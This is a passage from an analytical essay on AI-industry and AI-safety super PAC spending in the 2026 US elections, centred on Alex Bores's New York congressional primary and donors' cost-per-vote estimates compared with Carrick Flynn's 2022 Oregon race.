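He is right about Washington, and Leading the Future is not fully open either. It funds its own nonprofit, Build American AI, which almost certainly has other donors it does not name. Perplexity, which as a government contractor may not spend on elections, gave $100,000 through a separate legal entity. But Transformer fairly points out that Public First Action, unlike Leading the Future, uses its nonprofit as the main channel for election money. The sums grew after the criticism. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)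 reports that between April and June the nonprofit sent Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million, while Public First PAC, which names its donors, sent it $3.3 million.

Calling anonymous donations "pretty standard" is a poor defence for people who remember how Justice Unites Us hid Protect Our Future's money from Oregon voters. Anonymity may protect donors from harassment or career damage, but it also means that voters and other donors can't ask whether a donor made the money dishonestly.

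### Whether the safety side could win with less money

Eth at first expected the AI industry to reach "approximate political dominance" by Fairshake's method, but he changed his mind when news of Carson and Stewart's plan appeared. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, written in late 2025, he argued, without mentioning the 2022 elections, that $50 million on the safety side might be enough to hold off $100 million from the industry. He thought the contest might even leave supporters of regulation stronger than if neither side had spent anything.

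Part of his case was that advertising in a primary brings diminishing returns, so the side with less money gets more for each dollar. He also expected Leading the Future to spread its money over more causes, such as fights about data centres.

The rest of the argument was about politics. Polls show that voters in both parties distrust AI and want more regulation, and Eth thought most politicians privately agree with them. A politician may have to choose between voters and money when large donors are on only one side, so adding donors on the other side makes going with the voters the safe course. Two rival super PACs would also draw attention to the issue, making voters more likely to act on it. Politicians already knew that AI companies could spend heavily, so well-funded opposition to them would be more of a surprise.

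The Oregon race supports the point about diminishing returns, since the last few million dollars spent on Flynn helped him very little. But a smaller budget benefits from this only if it is spread across races, and Public First put more than half of its primary money into one. It also didn't have much less money than its rival. The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and Public First's share was $23.3 million, or 46%. The primaries therefore did little to test whether a network could succeed with half as much money as its rival.

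Eth was largely right about public opinion. Sledge found that by late October the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign-finance and industry observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The super PACs' biggest general-election bet then lost in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), although a candidate can lose for many reasons unrelated to a donor.

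He was less right to expect that voters would see Public First as on their side. Much of the anger Sledge describes is about data centres and lost jobs, not the catastrophic risks that worry many safety donors, and Sledge treats money from Anthropic and OpenAI executives alike as the industry's. Voters can't tell the two networks apart from an advertisement that never mentions AI. Axios judged in July that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

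The doubtful premise in Eth's argument is that a credible counterweight would keep politicians from being scared away from pro-safety positions. In April 2026, months after Public First had begun spending, Eric Neyman, the organiser whose analysis had persuaded Kaufman to give to Bores, heard from friends who worked on AI policy in Washington that members of Congress were being advised to avoid such positions for fear of Leading the Future. This account is second-hand.

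### Neyman's estimate for Bores

On 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign for New York's 12th congressional district, Neyman published a calculation of what donating to it would achieve. In the state Assembly, Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models. Neyman considered direct donations, which in 2026 were capped at $3,500 per person for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election.

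The district is safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered, and Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote in it. An extra donation changes the result only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly. Neyman gave him a 20% chance of winning, modelled how the vote might divide, and estimated a 1.6% chance that he would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. A rougher method gives a similar answer. If the winning margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, it has a 1-in-30 chance of being under one point. Multiplying that by a two-thirds chance that Bores finishes in the top two, and a one-half chance that he then finishes second, gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%.

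He then estimated the cost of a vote, starting from a rule of thumb of $100 for an ordinary primary and tripling it because New York advertising is expensive and the race would be well funded. At $300 each, 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. Spending that much would raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points by turning a narrow defeat into victory, so each percentage point would cost about $190,000.

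Neyman then valued a launch-day dollar at 2.5 times a dollar given in 2026, because early money helps a candidate win endorsements and discourages rivals, and campaigns announce their first-day totals. This lowered his estimate to about $75,000 per point. He also accounted for the risk that a stronger Bores might provoke Leading the Future. He thought the super PAC was 80% likely to be involved already, in which case he guessed that an extra $1 million for Bores would draw roughly $300,000 more in attacks. He guessed that the same $1 million would also add a 5% chance of drawing the super PAC into the race with $2 million. He treated super PAC money as a quarter as effective as the campaign's own, which makes the expected loss about 8.5%. He rounded this to 10%, which raised his estimate to about $85,000 per point, or $105,000 for money given later in 2025.

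This was more careful than anything Flynn's donors had in 2022. Snyder-Beattie had guessed at the effect of reaching a fundraising target, and one Flynn donor recalled, in a comment on *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, having no estimate of how much each dollar improved the odds. Habryka had feared in 2022 that supporters would hear only one side, but Neyman told readers that Bores was the underdog and asked for arguments against giving. He also warned that donations are public and could hurt someone's chances of a federal job, and he advised most AI policy researchers with no recent Democratic donations on record not to give small amounts.

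The value of a victory was far more speculative, and nobody could check the numbers behind it against an election result. Neyman estimated that electing Bores would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000. He multiplied a 5-point difference in risk between wise and unwise government decisions by Congress's 10% share of those decisions and by a 2% improvement in Congress, then doubled the result to account for higher offices Bores might hold.

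Three weeks later, Michael Dickens (2025) rebuilt the first half of the model in *Epistemic Spot Check*, using ranges instead of single figures. He accepted its structure and most of its inputs. His middle 50% range for the cost of a percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000, compared with the $49,000 to $210,000 he inferred from Neyman's post for donations made after launch day. The cost per vote was by far the weakest input. In fifteen minutes of searching, he had found one study of general elections in the 1990s that implied $145 per vote and a campaign mail experiment that implied an implausibly low cost.

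Dickens also thought the 10% discount for opposing money was too low, though he had no better number. He was probably right, but he underestimated the threat from super PAC spending because he mistakenly believed that super PACs may not advertise directly for or against a candidate. Protect Our Future ran such ads against Salinas, and Leading the Future eventually spent about $8 million against Bores.

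Both men could have learned from the Flynn race how expensive votes can be. Protect Our Future spent about $800 supporting Flynn for every vote he received. Some of those people would have voted for him anyway, so each vote gained by the spending cost more than that. A campaign can use money more effectively than a super PAC can, but $300 per vote was an optimistic estimate for a race that might attract millions of dollars in outside spending.

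In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, published two months before the primary, Neyman lowered his estimate of the votes that $3,500 would bring from twelve to about five, or $700 each. Bores had raised more than he expected and outside groups were spending much more, so further advertising would have less effect. The race also looked closer, which made each vote matter more. Neyman estimated that $3,500 would now raise Bores's chances of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is roughly $350,000 per point, four times the cost on launch day. Some of that increase was expected, because the benefit of giving early had gone.

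Neyman had also changed his mind about the attacks. By April Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million on them, and he thought they had helped Bores by bringing him favourable national coverage. He now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning. But he did not think the super PAC had necessarily made a mistake, because it wanted to make an example of Bores to frighten other politicians, and it could take credit for his defeat even if it had not caused it. For the same reason, he thought a Bores victory would be worth more than he had in October, since the race had become a public test of Leading the Future's power.

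## The 2026 elections as a test of the lessons

Alex Bores had most of what Flynn lacked. He had spent almost all his life on Manhattan's Upper East Side and already held a local party post when he first ran for the state Assembly, according to Citizens Union's *Voters Guide* (2022). He won, so by the time he ran for Congress he had the record in office that Eth had recommended after the Oregon race.

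In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Common Dreams quoted his reply that if the group's backers were scared of regulation by people who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves". He had been a data scientist at Palantir, a data analytics company, and says he quit over its work on immigration enforcement for the first Trump administration. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, focused its early attack advertisements on that job, and Bores's lawyers sent it a cease-and-desist letter calling them false and defamatory. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, had co-founded Palantir. Like Fairshake, the network attacked its target over something other than its own cause.

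### The Bankman-Fried mailer

In March 2026 Think Big sent voters a mailer about Bores and FTX. It said that Bores had once received more than $100,000 in support from Bankman-Fried and that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress", according to CoinDesk's report of 20 March, which BitcoinEthereumNews republished as *Sam Bankman Fried's past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*. A Think Big spokesperson said that Bores had "raked in" the money and would not acknowledge the connection. CoinDesk confirmed the sum in state election filings, and the Bores campaign did not answer its questions.

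Protect Our Future endorsed Bores in his June 2022 Assembly primary, as The Block reported at the time, and Gabe Bankman-Fried co-hosted a fundraiser for him, according to The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* (2022). CoinDesk found only one other state-level candidate in New York whom the PAC had helped, Lieutenant Governor Antonio Delgado. City & State's *A cryptocurrency billionaire is spending big in New York congressional primaries* (2022) also puts the PAC's spending on Delgado at more than $100,000.

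"Raked in" is probably misleading, though. Protect Our Future normally bought advertising itself, so we can infer that most of the $100,000 very likely never reached his campaign. The fundraiser may also have brought him some direct donations. Either way, the help came five months before FTX collapsed.

The claim about "buddies" in 2026 is weaker. Effective altruists such as Kaufman did donate to Bores, but belonging to the same movement as Bankman-Fried does not make someone his friend. If ties that loose counted, Leading the Future would also be linked to FTX. The Block listed Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of its largest funders, as donors in 2022 to GMI PAC, a cryptocurrency committee in which FTX's Ryan Salame was involved.

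The accounts of the mailer in CoinDesk and in *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (Grigera Naón, 2026) do not mention Flynn. Bores's opponents were using Bankman-Fried's fraud to taint him. Donors did discuss the Oregon defeat, and like Kaufman, they took it as a lesson about choosing candidates. Even fully learning that lesson would not have protected a donor from the mailer, because Bores's link to Bankman-Fried dated from before anyone knew of the fraud.

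### Who was paying for Bores

Leading the Future's larger charge was that Anthropic had bought Bores. Josh Vlasto told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Bores's rivals for the nomination repeated the charge. In a televised debate on 4 June, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, said that Bores was telling only half the story, because Anthropic and "a crypto billionaire" were paying to elect him (Izaguirre 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). Salinas and her allies had said much the same of Flynn. This time the billionaire was Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor who had pledged $3.5 million.

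Bores answered that AI megadonors had started the fight by pledging $10 million to stop him, and that everyone who supported regulation had then joined the other side. He called it "one ideology versus another" and denied that it was a fight between two companies. Brad Carson said Public First had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave it anything.

Vlasto was partly right, because Anthropic's employees had given millions to Public First's super PACs, even though the company barred its own gifts from being used in elections. But the order of events supports Bores. Leading the Future chose him as a target when Carson and Stewart were just starting to set up their network, and Larsen said that he got involved because of the threats. Leading the Future also had little standing to complain about dark money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026),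 a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules.

### Volunteers and hesitant donors

Effective altruists had given quickly to Flynn, but many potential donors to Bores held back. Tom Smith, who volunteered for the campaign and wrote about it shortly before the primary, recalled that the AI safety community was at first "shockingly skeptical" about donating. Many who refused on launch day were keen later, once others had given, although the argument had not changed and the money did less good by then. Smith estimates that a $3,500 donation brought Bores about 25 votes on launch day and about four by June. He does not mention Flynn or FTX as a reason for the skepticism, and he attributes his own earlier doubts to distrust of political statistics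 he had no time to check.

Smith thought volunteers could achieve a lot. He estimated that a good street canvasser gained about a third of a vote per hour and a poor one a tenth. He also estimated that 250 votes raised Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point, which would take 750 hours of good canvassing. The canvassers' own guesses were closer to one vote per hour, but Smith lowered them to allow for optimism and for voters who were just being polite. That was sensible, but he could not check how any of these people voted, and Neyman had guessed only one vote for every five to ten hours.

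Smith's account is better evidence of what voters had heard. The attack advertisements plainly affected some of them. One woman insisted that a full-page advertisement against Bores was a newspaper article, even after Smith pointed to the line naming who had paid for it. In the conversations he recounts, voters objected to Palantir, to Anthropic's support and to burdensome regulation, but nobody brought up Bankman-Fried. These are only a few conversations, but they suggest that the mailer did less harm than the Palantir advertisements. The attacks also gave volunteers their most efficient argument. Some voters were persuaded to support Bores within thirty seconds of hearing that one of Trump's biggest donors was funding the campaign against him.

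### The result and the money

Lasher won on 23 June. In the count after election night he had 39.1% to Bores's 35.0%, and The Information put the margin at 5,000 votes.

Smith had predicted that if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, people would feel short-changed and stop listening to Smith about elections. He thought they would be wrong to judge a bet by one result. That is fair, but the margin gives a sense of scale for his figures. At his estimate of 25 votes each, 200 more maximum donations on launch day would have closed the gap, while in June it would have taken 1,250. Smith also imagined 100 enthusiasts canvassing all day for two weeks, which he called unprecedented for a congressional race. By his figures, they would have gained Bores about 3,400 votes, too few for him to win.

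Outside groups spent about $19 million supporting Bores and $8 million attacking him, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Estimates of Public First's share range from roughly $12 million in Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* to about $15 million in Stan. Sledge found in federal records that Public First and Leading the Future together spent $21.3 million on the race, and subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves about $13 million for Public First. On that figure, other groups and donors, including Larsen, account for the remaining $6 million or so spent supporting Bores.

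Those totals leave out the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put behind Lasher. With that included, the two sides were almost level, at $19 million for Bores and $18 million for Lasher or against Bores.

### Flynn and Bores compared

| | Flynn, Oregon 2022 | Bores, New York 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record in office | None | State legislator, first elected in 2022 |
| Local support | Grew up in the area, but had few local donors or endorsements | Lifelong resident with his state senator's endorsement; the retiring congressman endorsed Lasher |
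| Outside money in support | $12.3 million | About $19 million |
| Outside money on the other side | Over $1 million for Salinas | $8 million against Bores, $10 million for Lasher |
| Vote share | 19%, second of nine | 35%, second of five |
| Main attack | An outsider with a crypto billionaire behind him | His job at Palantir and the sources of his support |

Eth's advice to back people with experience holds up fairly well. Bores won a much larger share of the vote than Flynn, against opponents who included a Kennedy. If 5,000 votes were about four percentage points, Bores received about 42,000 votes. Outside groups therefore spent about $450 per vote supporting him, compared with about $950 for Flynn, even though advertising costs more in New York. Bores also had months of national coverage and fewer opponents, so experience does not explain all of the difference.

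It also gave Bores no advantage over Lasher, who sat in the same Assembly, had previously held several posts in New York government, and had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the congressman whose seat was open. Donors who asked only whether Bores had a record, or whether local people had elected him before, would have found that the answer was yes but missed Lasher's advantages. Flynn and Bores each lost to a state legislator with stronger support from the local party.

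The New York race also supports the warning from Oregon that heavy spending draws a response. Bloomberg had pledged $5 million to Lasher by April and eventually gave $10 million, though he may have planned to all along. Either way, his money offset much of the advantage that Public First's donors were paying for.

### Intimidation, waste or local politics

Supporters of regulation say Leading the Future's attempt to frighten politicians failed. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that the network did not celebrate when he lost. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his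 race for the Utah state Senate. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

Calvin has a stake in this account, and the polls can't show whether it is right, because a little-known candidate with $19 million of outside support would probably have risen anyway. Smith's conversations suggest that the advertisements lost Bores some votes and won him others. The network's later caution is better evidence, because it shows how people with money at stake judged the result. But the threat of attack spending can still influence politicians who notice that Bores lost, and that he needed more than $2 of help for every $1 spent attacking him. Public First could not provide that much help to many candidates at once. Bores himself had made the result matter more by writing, in a 16 June article listed on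 The Nation's *Alex Bores* page, that every other politician would learn from the race whether AI could be checked at all.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks the safety side wasted its money and is now making excuses. Carson had called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", and Kovacevich replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, but it couldn't. He was equally critical of Leading the Future, which had spent $8 million and ended up with a congressman who also favours regulating AI.

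Local politics explains Lasher's win better than either reading does. He was expected to win, Nadler and Bloomberg backed him, and most people were not voting on AI. In a national survey by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, even after rising faster than any other. The race is therefore equally weak evidence that opposing the AI industry loses elections or that supporting regulation wins them.

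### Funding a candidate or lobbying the winner

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Before the vote, Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way." If so, it is unclear why his network spent $13 million on choosing between the candidates. A forum writer's 2022 argument for lobbying whoever wins is strong here, since the favourite was already a sympathetic legislator.

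Co-sponsorship is a modest commitment, however. The bill had 34 co-sponsors, while Bores helped write it and used his political capital to get it passed. In Congress the two might vote alike on AI, but Bores would have been more likely to draft the bills and persuade colleagues to support them. Lasher goes further than Bores in supporting a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. A donor worried about catastrophic risks may care much less about data centres than Ball's side of the industry does. Still, anyone estimating the value of electing Bores should have compared him with Lasher, and the gain over Lasher was smaller than the gain over a typical Democrat.

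The better defence of the spending is that Public First was trying to protect a politician whom its opponents had singled out. Bankman-Fried chose Flynn himself, whereas Leading the Future in effect chose Bores for Public First by attacking him. Public First could not look for a cheaper race or a weaker rival without leaving the sponsor of the RAISE Act to face those attacks alone. This helps explain why it concentrated its money on one primary. It also means that an opponent can decide where the safety side spends its money, and can choose a race that the safety side will probably lose.

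It is unclear how much goodwill the spending lost. After beating Bores, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" on election night that he would not take his cues from either of them. He also promised, however, to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. Public First's side had at least spent its money praising Bores, and even Salinas had been open to advice from Flynn after the attacks on her.

### The November results

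Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, most of it in the primaries.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would have won without it. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network could have spent more. It had $34 million in hand at its last report before the election, according to Bot Mutiny, and finished with just over $20 million. In October even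 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was weaker. According to a Fortune tally of the closest races, cited by Stan, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Supporting both parties gives a group allies whichever party wins Congress, but in a strongly Democratic year it also meant spending money on Republicans who were likely to lose. Protect Our Future didn't face that risk because it stayed in Democratic primaries.

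Safe seats also make it hard to judge Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Its most expensive failure was in Ohio, where the industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. His defeat in 2024 had been the best evidence that Fairshake could end a career.
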